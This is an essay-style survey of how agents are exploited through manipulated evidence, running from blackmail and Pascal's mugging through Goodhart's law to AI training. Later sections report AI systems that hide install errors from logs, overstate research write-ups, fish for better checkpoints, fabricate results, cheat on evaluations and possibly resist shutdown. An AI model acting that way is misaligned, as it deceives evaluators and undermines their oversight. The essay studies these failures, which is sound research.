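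Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act only by what the act would cause. Once the virus is out, such an agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, which he would not do if he knew that the agent would refuse to pay.

In their other case, the researcher exploits the AI with a message that is entirely true. The AI thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is one and predicts whether the AI would pay him $100 million if it received his message. He sends the message only if either there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

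| | An agent that would pay | An agent that would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No scandal (99.6%) | Gets the message and loses $100 million | Gets no message and loses nothing |
| Scandal (0.4%) | Gets no message and loses $150 million | Gets the message and loses $150 million |
| Average loss | $100.2 million | $0.6 million |

An evidential decision theorist judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Given the message, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so this agent pays, although paying can't prevent one. A causal decision theorist refuses here but pays in the virus case.

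*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that an agent act as it would ideally have committed itself to act, even if it never made the commitment. The agent treats the researcher's prediction as something that depends on its own decision procedure, so it refuses to pay to stop the virus. According to the paper, nobody yet has a general method for working out which facts depend on a decision procedure in this way.

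People can't show a blackmailer their source code, so they need other ways to convince him that they won't pay. Schelling suggests that someone could defeat extortion by having his assets legally impounded or by breaking the hand he signs cheques with. He also mentions that English law once treated paying off coastal pirates as a serious offence, and such a law makes a refusal to pay more believable.

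Refusing is costly when the threat comes anyway. If the researcher always targets agents that pay, refusing is better on average only if the chance that he targets an agent that refuses is less than two-thirds. An agent that refuses after he has released the virus must also disregard a true warning that paying would save it $50 million. But it doesn't have to disregard everything he tells it. In the scandal case, an agent that refuses can still believe the message and use what it has learned.

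Committing to refuse doesn't solve Pascal's problem, because an expected-value maximiser with no ceiling on value will decline to make the commitment if the promised reward is large enough. Suppose one mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being genuine, and everyone else attracted by Pascal's reputation for paying is a liar. If they all promise 10¹⁸ happy days, the possibly genuine offer is worth 100 days in expectation. Each payment loses him one day, so he should commit to refusing if paying would attract more than 100 muggers. If they all promise 10³⁰ days, he should commit only if paying would attract more than 10¹⁴.

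### Epistemic learned helplessness

A person can also refuse to let a persuader change her beliefs. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and the rebuttals to those rebuttals too. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another. Since he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, he decided to trust the professors and ignore any argument against them, however good it sounded.

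Alexander points out that Bayes' rule requires this if false arguments are as convincing as true ones. In many fields, true arguments are probably slightly more convincing. Suppose an agent finds 90 per cent of true arguments convincing and 60 per cent of false ones. A convincing argument for a claim she thinks 1 per cent likely should raise her estimate to 1.5 per cent, so she loses little by ignoring it. But ten independent ones should raise it to 37 per cent, and if she ignores them one at a time, she stays at 1 per cent. Ten arguments from the same persuader deserve much less weight, because he may have left out the ones that don't convince people.

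Alexander uses the policy only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but thinks most people should use it far more widely. He concedes that people without this defence, though more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy, are also the only ones who can find out that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. The policy also protects whatever a person already believes, and he notes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. An adversary can also try to influence the experts a person relies on, as the tobacco industry did when it sent its pamphlet to doctors.

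### Stopping to think

A milder policy is to think for longer about any argument whose form others could exploit. Suppose someone argues that an agent should pay for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. The agent considers whether routinely accepting such arguments would let people with different aims exploit her. If it would, she takes more time before acting, even if she has no particular reason to suspect this person. The policy is inspired by logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that no trader with limited computing power can exploit those probabilities indefinitely.

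This agent doesn't reject any evidence outright, but she loses genuine opportunities that expire while she is thinking. An adversary who knows her policy can set a short deadline. Extra time helps only if she can find a flaw in the argument, and Pascal could study the mugger's arithmetic for years without finding one.

*Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* lists what a general method for detecting adversaries would probably have to do. It should leave the agent's probabilities unchanged when nobody is trying to manipulate her. It should also penalise adversaries less intelligent than she is, with a penalty that grows with the gap in intelligence. Thinking longer is least useful against the most capable adversaries because, as the post acknowledges, she could not tell a vastly more intelligent adversary from an honest source.

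### Planting false leads

An agent can also turn an adversary's search for useful evidence against him. Echenique and He (2021), in *Screening p-Hackers*, consider researchers who search a large dataset for anything that happens to match an outcome. One of them might find a genetic variant that is present in everyone with a disease and absent in everyone else, and report it as the cause. To catch such data-miners, the owner of the data randomly flips some entries in the copy she releases, and a policymaker checks proposals against the original. Some variants match the disease perfectly in the copy but not in the original, and Echenique and He call these baits.

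Suppose the data cover 100 people and the owner flips 1 per cent of the entries. If a variant matches perfectly in the copy, the probability that it also matches perfectly in the original is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366, so 63.4 per cent of the matches a data-miner finds are baits. He knows this, but he can't do better than propose one of the matches. An informed researcher starts with only two candidates, the true cause and a variant that is always present when the true cause is absent. She can pick the wrong one only if the flips hit at least half of her 200 entries, which almost never happens.

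With more noise, the owner catches more data-miners but eventually misleads informed researchers too. If a share h of researchers are data-miners and there are N people in the data, the best proportion of entries to flip is

[h ÷ (1 − h) ÷ C]^(1/(N − 1))

up to a maximum of a half, where C is the number of ways to choose N things from 2N − 1. With ten people in the data and equal numbers of data-miners and informed researchers, this is 28 per cent. About 96 per cent of the data-miners' proposals then fail the check, whereas all of them would pass without noise. Informed researchers miss the true cause about 2 per cent of the time.

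The loss is this small because the informed researchers have only two candidates, which are as different as possible. Someone who explores the data honestly without a hypothesis falls for baits as often as a data-miner does, so the owner may also lose true discoveries that begin with exploration. Noise becomes less effective if the owner keeps releasing new versions of the same data, because data-miners can compare them. Echenique and He find that she should eventually stop adding noise, even though data-mining then goes unchecked.

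## How this exploitation relates to Goodhart's law and proxy objectives

Echenique and He's baits catch data-miners because a match in the released copy is only a proxy for a match in the original. Alignment researchers worry that an AI system could likewise find outcomes that score well on a measurable proxy for people's wishes but badly on what people want. They usually discuss this problem as Goodhart's law. An agent that acts on manipulated evidence is also pursuing something that differs from what it wants, but the two failures have different causes and might be prevented in different ways.

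### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They name four variants.

Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimiser's curse. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a coach who picks a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to play better, but height is only one factor in ability, so the tallest players will usually be less outstanding at basketball than they are in height.

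Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails at extreme values of the proxy. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in normal weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Someone who has learned from ordinary days how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage from the worst storms. This can happen even with a perfect gauge, if they have fitted a straight line to a curve that only looks straight over the range they have observed.

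Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts to raise the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but a farmer can't end a drought by carrying one.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with different goals breaks the link between a measure and the goal it stands for. That agent may already have its own aims and exploit a measure that someone else uses, like the box seller, who wanted to sell boxes whatever rule the buyer followed. Or the measure may create the motive. In a story that may be a legend, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more of them. The liars who arrived once an agent had a reputation for paying strangers were more like the cobra breeders.

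Demski and Garrabrant think the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law tends to appear last as optimisation gets stronger. It is also the hardest to detect early, because an adversary has a reason to behave well until testing ends.

### Why an adversary needs only the top scores

In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, Garrabrant argues that an adversary needs to break the link between a proxy and the goal only where the proxy is highest. Suppose a company rewards the programmers who write the most lines of code, because more lines usually mean more of a working product. One programmer would rather slack off, so he writes a script that generates useless lines. The company rewards only the highest counts, so he just needs his to be among them, even if line counts still track useful work for everyone else.

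In another of Garrabrant's examples, the proxy takes each whole value from 0 to 1,000 once, and the true value equals the proxy except at 1,000, where it is zero. The proxy and the true value still have a correlation of 0.994 across all 1,001 options, but an agent that picks the option with the highest proxy gets nothing. An adversary could create this pattern by spoiling a single option, and a buyer who inspected 50 options at random would have a 95 per cent chance of missing it.

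An adversary can also steer a choice by filtering the options beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant give a short algebraic model of this, which a hiring example can illustrate. Suppose a company cares only about competence, but gives each candidate one point for competence and one for charm, and hires people with two points. An employment agency wants to place its friends. Half of all candidates are competent, half are charming and half are friends of the agency, and the three traits are independent. The agency puts forward only charming friends and charmless strangers. Half of the people on its list are friends, so a simple count shows no favouritism. But only the friends on the list can score two points, so everyone the company hires is competent and a friend of the agency.

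### The agent's estimate as a proxy

The buyer who saw the best of ten scans fits the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Her goal is true value, her proxy is her own estimate, and the seller is a second optimiser. Garrabrant's argument explains why manipulating her can take little effort. She acts only on the option she ranks highest, so the seller doesn't need to change her other estimates.

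An estimate of expected value combines probabilities with values, and either may be a proxy that works only in familiar cases. An agent may judge everyday probabilities well because it gets plenty of feedback on them, yet be unable to tell whether an event has a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰. Overstating a probability 10,000-fold distorts the estimate as much as overstating a payoff 10,000-fold. Pascal's mugging then looks like extremal Goodhart brought about by an adversary. The mugger presents a case where the agent's probability estimates are unreliable, and the agent goes on maximising as if they were reliable. If so, the agent should optimise less hard in unfamiliar cases, and avoid such choices until it understands them better.

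But some exploitation involves no Goodhart effect. The rebuilt scanner and the prosecutor's test left the buyer's and the judge's estimates right on average, so the relationship between estimate and value did not collapse. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* includes regret in its definition. A change in the proxy must bring less of the goal than people expected, and when they learn this, they must see that they should have acted differently. The judge's case meets neither condition, because she gets the proportion of just verdicts she expected and would follow the same rule again.

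| Case | Who optimises | Where the error lies | Regret on learning the facts | Would better reasoning help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who sees the best of ten scans | Buyer and seller | Beliefs about how the evidence arose | Yes | Yes |
| Judge who relies on the prosecutor's test | Judge and prosecutor | Nowhere | Over wrongful convictions, but not over her rule | No |
| Pascal with the mugger | Pascal and mugger | His probabilities, if anywhere | Almost certainly | Disputed |
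| Agent with a wrong objective | The agent alone | The objective | No | No, and it may make things worse |

### Objectives that leave something out

An agent with a wrong objective can do harm even without an adversary or false beliefs. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model of this by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In this model, people value several features of the world, resources are limited, and the agent maximises a proxy that counts only some of those features. The basic model contains no uncertainty, so nobody could mislead the agent.

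In Neth's example, the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources allow any combination for which

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

True value is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises x alone. If both features start at 3, it might take this path:

| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
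| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first because the agent is using spare resources. Once those run out, it can add happiness only by giving up beauty, and the final step gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness. The agent foresaw this and achieved its objective, so it regrets nothing. Better reasoning would only get it to the same outcome sooner. The people who set the objective have reason for regret, whereas the box buyer both makes the choice and bears the loss.

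Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under the model's assumptions, an agent that fully maximises its proxy drives every feature the proxy ignores to its lowest possible value. This need not leave people worse off than before. If happiness and beauty had both started at 2, true value would have risen from 4 to 4.25. According to Neth, harm is guaranteed if some ignored feature is now above its minimum and every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. He gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. If publishing papers of no significance would leave its research worse than it is today, however many it published, maximising the count will eventually do harm.

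One remedy Neth considers is to watch the results and stop when they get worse. This requires people to recognise a decline in something they couldn't measure well enough to put in the objective. The damage may also appear late or have another cause, such as an adversary. An AI system may also resist being switched off.

The programmer's script can produce either kind of failure, depending on how his employer uses the line count. A manager who wants a working product treats the count as evidence and will stop paying him if she finds out about the script. An AI manager whose objective is the line count itself would have no reason to stop, and might run the script on every computer in the building. The programmer could exploit the AI manager without deceiving it by openly offering to sell it the script.

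Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar contrast in agents that learn from rewards. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, an agent whose objective is to have the button pressed has a reason to seize it. An agent could instead judge each plan by its current estimate of what is valuable. It would then rate a plan to seize the button poorly, because the button is only evidence of value. But somebody still has to specify how the agent learns what people value, and the agent might find it easier to change their values than to satisfy them, for example by giving them a drug that makes them want only the drug.

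### Borrowers who adapt to a credit score

A lender that uses a credit score may have the right objective and still face Goodhart's law, because borrowers can change the evidence. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models this kind of problem. The law takes its name from a remark by Charles Goodhart, the paper's second author. Applied to credit, the model has a lender use old, honest data to estimate how well some measure predicts repayment, then publish a scoring formula. New borrowers then decide how much to inflate their figures.

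Suppose the formula gives a measure a weight of β, and inflating the measure by an amount a costs a borrower c × a² ÷ 2. He gains βa in score, so it pays him to inflate until

a = β ÷ c

which makes his score too high by β² ÷ c. With a weight of 2 and a c of 4, each borrower inflates his figure by 0.5, gains 1 point and pays 0.5 for it.

Every score is 1 point too high, so the lender can subtract 1 point from each and predict as well as before. The borrowers now gain nothing overall from inflating their scores, but they have to keep doing it. A borrower who stopped would save 0.5, but the lender would still subtract the point, leaving that borrower's score 1 point too low.

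If the cost depends on the percentage by which a borrower inflates his figure, borrowers with higher true figures add more, and the lender has to change the weight. In the same example, the lender should cut it from 2 to about 1.46. Borrowers then overstate their figures by about 37 per cent, which restores the original predictions.

Hennessy and Goodhart also propose a procedure for more complicated cases. For each candidate formula, the lender works out how past borrowers would have gamed it, alters their data to match, and keeps the formula that predicts best on the altered data. They point out that a lender who ignores borrowers' gaming costs will give the measures more weight than is best for society. Averaging two formulas can reduce those costs, because borrowers put less effort into inflating a measure that has less weight. If the two formulas share no measures and would lead to equal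 gaming costs, their average leads to half the gaming costs of either one.

These exact corrections rely on the lender knowing what manipulation costs. Frankel and Kartik recommended giving data less weight when people differ in their ability to game it. Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart’s Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, find that giving it more weight is sometimes better. In one version of their model, each borrower either inflates his figure by a fixed amount or leaves it alone, and only he knows what inflating it would cost him. If honest figures predict repayment weakly, the lender should reduce the weight on reported figures to discourage manipulation. If they predict it strongly, he may do better to increase the weight until every borrower inflates, because he can then subtract the same amount from every figure.

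They also find that in the standard statistical models of default, riskier borrowers have more reason to cheat, because the same improvement in score saves them more interest. The worst borrowers' scores therefore tend to have the largest errors. As with the linked errors that Majka and El-Mhamdi studied, picking the highest scores can do more harm than if the errors were independent of quality.

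### Hypotheses that manipulate

Some researchers think an agent's own hypotheses could also contain adversaries. Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu expanded it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The argument concerns Solomonoff induction, which formalises Occam's razor by favouring short programs.

Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in one of them. These beings might realise that agents elsewhere use Solomonoff induction, and that such an agent would treat part of their universe as a prediction about its future. They could then make that part predict the agent's observations correctly for years. Once the agent faced an important decision, they could switch to whatever prediction would make it do what they wanted.

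Garrabrant treats this as adversarial Goodhart. The agent wants a hypothesis that will always predict well, and its proxy is a hypothesis that has predicted well so far. Under Bayes' rule, evidence doesn't change the relative probability of an honest program and a manipulative one while both make the same predictions. If the manipulative program is ten bits longer, it stays 1,024 times less probable than the honest one. If it is ten bits shorter, it stays 1,024 times more probable, and the agent will believe it when the predictions diverge. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's persuader similarly wins by offering a story that fits the known record.

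The manipulators' program might be shorter because an honest program has to describe both a universe and where in it the agent's observations occur, whereas the manipulators can work out for themselves which observers are worth influencing.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth says he has partly given up his earlier view that this was not an attack. He had argued that if the best possible reasoning leads to the conclusion that we may be in a simulation whose makers will interfere with it, we should take the possibility seriously too. His original objection has some force if the agent's prior is right, because following it is then no mistake. But a prior that favours short programs is a choice, and designers who chose it for convenience may not want to accept everything that follows from it.

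The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different doubt in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*. To manipulate an agent, the simulated beings must understand its prior well enough to control what it predicts. The argument therefore works only if understanding the prior this well takes less computing power than using it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, because the same problem usually has both slow and fast solutions. It is hard to say whether a fast enough solution exists here, since no computer can run full Solomonoff induction.

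David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that this exploitation doesn't require Solomonoff induction. Another kind of agent might also suspect that it is in a simulation and choose whatever it thinks the simulation's makers would reward. This resembles a Pascal's mugging in which the agent infers the mugger's offer without ever meeting him.

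Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so the argument gives little evidence about how likely the problem is in practice. Demski and Garrabrant draw the more general lesson that a search through a large enough space of possible strategies or programs is bound to include some adversarial ones. Whether training selects AI systems that mislead their evaluators is a separate question that researchers can test.

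### Putting uncertainty into the objective

To avoid the danger of a fixed proxy, an agent could spread its probability over several objectives and maximise the expected result. Stuart Armstrong defends this approach in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* with a worked example. An agent has 1,000 units to spend on 1,005 things. It knows five things that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Spending x units on something raises its level from zero to about √x.

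If the agent's objective includes only the five known things, it spends 200 on each, raising each to a level of 14, and nothing on anything else. The average level of the 105 things people care about is then 0.67. If the agent instead maximises the expected average of all 105, it spends about 67 on each known thing and two-thirds of a unit on each of the others, and the average rises to about 1.17.

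Armstrong then makes the objective more cautious. People may find a world terrible if it lacks even one thing they care about, so he tells the agent to maximise the lowest level among the 105. It now raises all 1,005 to a level of about 1. He also considers a case where some things take 40 times as many resources to raise as others. If there are only a few of these, the agent neglects them, accepting the risk that people care about them. If there are 40, the chance that people care about none of them is about 1.4 per cent, so the agent has to raise them too.

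When a reader asked how the model deals with adversaries, Armstrong answered, "It doesn't, not really." An adversary could even exploit the agent's caution. Suppose he invents 25 more things and makes the agent certain that people care about them, and each takes 40 times as many resources to raise as one of the original 1,005. To bring everything to the same level, the agent would have to spend about half its budget on the invented things.

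Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), doubts that uncertainty about the objective solves the problem, even without an adversary. An average of several slightly wrong objectives is itself slightly wrong, and may also fail under strong optimisation. Suppose an AI system gives the true objective a probability of 40 per cent and divides the other 60 per cent among false ones. One plan scores 50 out of 100 on every objective. Another scores 0 on the true objective and 100 on all the others, so its expected score is 60 and the system chooses it. The system is sure to give the true objective some consideration only if it assigns that objective a probability above a half.

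The system could instead raise each score to the power of its objective's probability and multiply the results. The first plan would still score 50, but the second would score 0. Demski mentions this rule but suspects that it has other problems. Armstrong replies that the true objective probably involves steep losses when something important is missing, so a system that knows this will rarely sacrifice anything important completely. Demski agrees that this information helps but isn't sure that it is enough.

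Demski also worries that Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. The world is far more complicated than any agent inside it, so all of the agent's hypotheses may be false, and it may keep making the same error however much it learns. Demski therefore wants agents to be calibrated, which means correcting errors that show up in their record. If options that an agent rated above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, it should lower its ratings of such options. Calibration works for errors the agent has seen many times, but not for rare extremes. It also wouldn't stop an adversary who gave honest evidence until the stakes were high enough, because his record would be perfect until then.

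*AISC team report* (2023), from AI Safety Camp, reaches a similar conclusion. An agent whose beliefs captured all the available information about people's goals would avoid Goodhart's law as far as anyone with that information could. But it is hard to choose a prior and compute the consequences, and the actions that look best are usually very different from those the designers have much data on. The agent therefore has to rely most on its prior when judging these actions, for which it has the least evidence to check that prior.

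### Quantilisation

Demski thinks resisting adversaries probably requires some randomness, as in games where a predictable player loses. One way to add it is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions instead of taking the action with the highest estimated value.

Demski and Garrabrant explain the guarantee this provides. The designers first need a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might ordinarily take, for which the proxy's average error is at most c. The agent ranks these actions by the proxy, discards all but the best fraction f, and picks one of the rest at random. On average, it overestimates the value of its choice by at most

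c ÷ f

because in the worst case all of the error is in the fraction it kept. If c is 1, an agent that keeps the best tenth will overestimate by at most 10 on average, and one that keeps the best hundredth by at most 100. Designers who can accept an average overestimate of r should therefore set f to c ÷ r.

In Garrabrant's example with 1,001 options, a maximiser picks the spoiled option and gets nothing. A quantiliser that picks from the top ten gets one of the nine good ones 90 per cent of the time and averages 895.5.

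A quantiliser also has some protection against Pascal's mugger, because the size of his promise affects only where paying him ranks among her options. Suppose handing a wallet to a stranger who promises miracles makes up one in a million of an agent's ordinary actions. If she keeps the best 1 per cent, the chance that she pays him is at most one in 10,000, even if he promises 3↑↑↑↑3 happy days. But if a mugger could make her choose afresh 10,000 times, his chance of getting the wallet at least once would be up to 63 per cent. The agent would also be just as unlikely to take a real opportunity that was equally rare among her ordinary actions.

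The protection depends on keeping adversaries out of the trusted distribution. If a seller can plant ten worthless options among a thousand and give them the highest estimates, those ten fill the top 1 per cent, and the agent is certain to pick one. The formula accounts for this, because the planted options raise c, but designers who don't know about those options will set f too low. An agent that learns what is ordinary by watching a marketplace could be easy to fool in this way.

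A reader of Demski's post objected that people's values are too fragile for this method, since most of the best 1 per cent of ways to arrange the Earth's atoms would still be worthless to them. Demski replied that a quantiliser picks from actions or plans, and random movements of a robot's motors are unlikely to rearrange the planet. Demski and Garrabrant still see serious gaps in the method. Nobody has a general way to find a trusted distribution or to estimate its average error. Designers may also be tempted to keep lowering f, because the results can seem to improve until the system suddenly fails. Finally, a quantiliser that builds a successor has no particular reason to make it a quantiliser too.

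## AI systems as suppliers and receivers of misleading evidence

Developers usually train an AI system to get the highest score it can from an evaluator. The evaluator often sees only part of what the system did, so she estimates the value of its work from a log, summary or report that the system produced. Training then reinforces whatever behaviour earned a high estimate. Manipulated evidence and a flawed proxy are the same problem here, because the evaluator's estimate is the proxy, and the system being trained to raise that estimate also supplies the evidence for it.

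### The return the evaluator believes in

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models. The evaluator compares two pieces of work and picks the better one, and the training process infers from many such choices how much she values each kind of work. Earlier analyses assumed that she sees everything the system does. Lang and colleagues assume that she sees only an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief B about the full sequence of events s. If G(s) is the true value of those events, called the return, she believes the return to be

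R(o) = Σ B(s given o) × G(s)

She prefers observation o to observation o′ with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × [R(o) − R(o′)]))

where a higher β means that she chooses more consistently. Given enough comparisons, her choices reveal the difference in believed return between any two observations. A training process that takes those choices at face value therefore favours whatever behaviour has the highest believed return on average.

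In the paper's smallest example, an AI system has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the driver is worth 1, installing CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The system can also switch off error messages, which keeps a failure out of the log. A hidden failure subtracts a further r because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

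If the log reports the driver and doesn't mention CUDA, either the system stopped after the driver, for a return of 1, or it hid a failure, for a return of −4 − r. If she gives the hidden failure a probability of h, the believed return is

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h × (5 + r)

A failure that appears in the log has a return of −4. Hiding it therefore pays whenever h is below 5 ÷ (5 + r). If r is 1, hiding pays unless she is more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Suppose h is a half and the CUDA installation succeeds half the time:

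| What the system does | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the last option, although it is worth less than honest logging. When Lang and colleagues ran the training with a simulated evaluator, the system switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the point the formula predicts.

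The evaluator's belief may have been accurate before training. But once the system always tries CUDA and hides its errors, every silent log comes from a hidden failure, and h should be 1. If she knew this, she would value hiding at its true return of 3, and honest logging would score higher. Lang and colleagues show that the believed return is right on average if the evaluator is an ideal Bayesian who knows exactly how the system behaves, though they call this case unrealistic. Similarly, the box buyer was safe from losses only while she knew how many scans had been run to produce a green light.

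Even when the evaluator suspects hidden failures, training can select the wrong behaviour. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, so the system should stop after the driver. If the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure, she believes stopping has a return of −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the likely error has a return of −2.5, so training selects that instead. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work instead of planning the next step. They prove that if the evaluator's observation depends only on what happened, and training selects a behaviour worse than the best one, then the system is inflating her estimate, overjustifying itself, or both.

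Developers can improve the result by making the training process account for what the evaluator can see and how she interprets it. In three of four test cases where ordinary training missed the best behaviour, training with this correction found it, once by luck. It failed in the fourth, the half-and-half case in the table. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not error messages were on, so developers can infer only the average value of the two from her choices. The training process may then overvalue success with the messages off. The correction also requires developers to know the evaluator's beliefs, which vary from person to person.

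### Over-optimising a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI had already measured what happens when a system optimises an inaccurate score too hard, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated a large reward model's scores as the true ones and trained smaller reward models to reproduce them. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models and tracked the large model's scores for those answers.

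That score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of a standard statistical measure called the KL divergence. When they generated n answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the large model's score followed

d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. This curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the score followed

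d × (α − β × log d)

which returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

They chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, which raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Training the small reward models on more data generally reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the models did little better than chance.

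Independent, normally distributed errors could not explain the fall, because under the standard Bayesian formula a higher measured score always indicates a higher true one. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that another kind of error was involved. They did not think it was adversarial Goodhart, because they expected only models stronger than theirs to manipulate the reward model.

### Overstated research reports

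Much stronger models now write up their own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

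On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15 per cent once Epoch AI accounted for the method's slowness and excluded gains from repeating runs. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave chance more opportunities to produce a good score and so used the optimiser's curse to inflate the result. In their transcripts, both models acknowledged that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. The write-ups gave a better impression than the transcripts, because Fable 5's mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

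Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, even though these had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, which makes them a case of selective disclosure. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly reconstructing the human method, which it had probably memorised in training, but it did not disclose this.

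Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. In documentation for the model quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of "fabricating research results". Fabrication is worse than anything Owen and Bye describe in the write-ups, because a reader who knew about every run could still be wrong about what happened in those runs.

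### Overstatement and intent

A misleading report doesn't prove that a model meant to mislead. Owen and Bye leave open how far the behaviour they saw was intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherence. The transcripts are good evidence that the models had worked out how the reruns would affect their scores, but weaker evidence of why the write-ups left things out, since a model may omit an awkward detail because training never rewarded including one.

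Lang and colleagues' model doesn't require intention either. They say a system "deceptively inflates" its performance if, compared with the best behaviour, it makes the evaluator overestimate the return by more and believe the return is higher. Training can produce such behaviour by trial and error. Epoch AI tested finished models, so its results don't show whether training produced the overstatement in this way. Lang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 as more direct evidence that training can produce deceptive behaviour when evaluators see only part of the work or have little time.

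A given report misleads the evaluator just as much whether or not the model intended it to, but intent affects how she should treat the next one. If a model overstates every result by the same amount, she can subtract that amount, as the lender did with inflated credit scores. But if the model is trying to raise her estimate, it may respond to the correction by overstating more, or by moving the overstatement to places she doesn't check.

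Checking can make concealment unprofitable even when she can't tell what a model intends. Suppose a checker in the CUDA example exposes a share q of hidden failures. With r = 1 and h = ½, an exposed failure has a believed return of −5 and an unexposed one has −2. Hiding is then worse than admitting the failure, at −4, if

−5q − 2 × (1 − q) < −4

so the checker has to catch more than two-thirds of hidden failures. If the evaluator comes to trust silent logs completely because someone is checking them, an unexposed failure has a believed return of 1, and the checker has to catch more than five-sixths.

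AI systems may be able to do some of this work. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well AI systems detect errors in papers that evaluate public policies. In early 2025 the best systems found about 30 per cent of the errors, and in July 2026 one found 99 per cent in the part of the test that used single errors. However, a checker that reads only the paper is unlikely to notice that unsuccessful runs have been left out, whereas Epoch AI's reviewers could compare the write-ups with transcripts. A system trained against a particular checker may also learn to make the errors that checker misses.

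### Training towards known tests

Developers can also make the evidence about a model misleading by training it for the tests they expect. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game between a developer and an evaluator. The evaluator wants models to do well on every task that matters but can test them on only some of those tasks.

Suppose an evaluator can test only two of an AI model's four equally important skills. The developer has 100 units of effort, and putting x units into a skill raises the model's performance on it to √x. If the evaluator announces which two skills she will test, the developer puts 50 units into each of them. The model then averages 7.1 on the tests but only 3.5 across all four skills. If she keeps her choice secret and he thinks each skill is equally likely to be tested, he puts 25 units into each of the four, and the model averages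 5 both on the tests and overall. Secrecy therefore lowers the test score but makes the model better and the score accurate.

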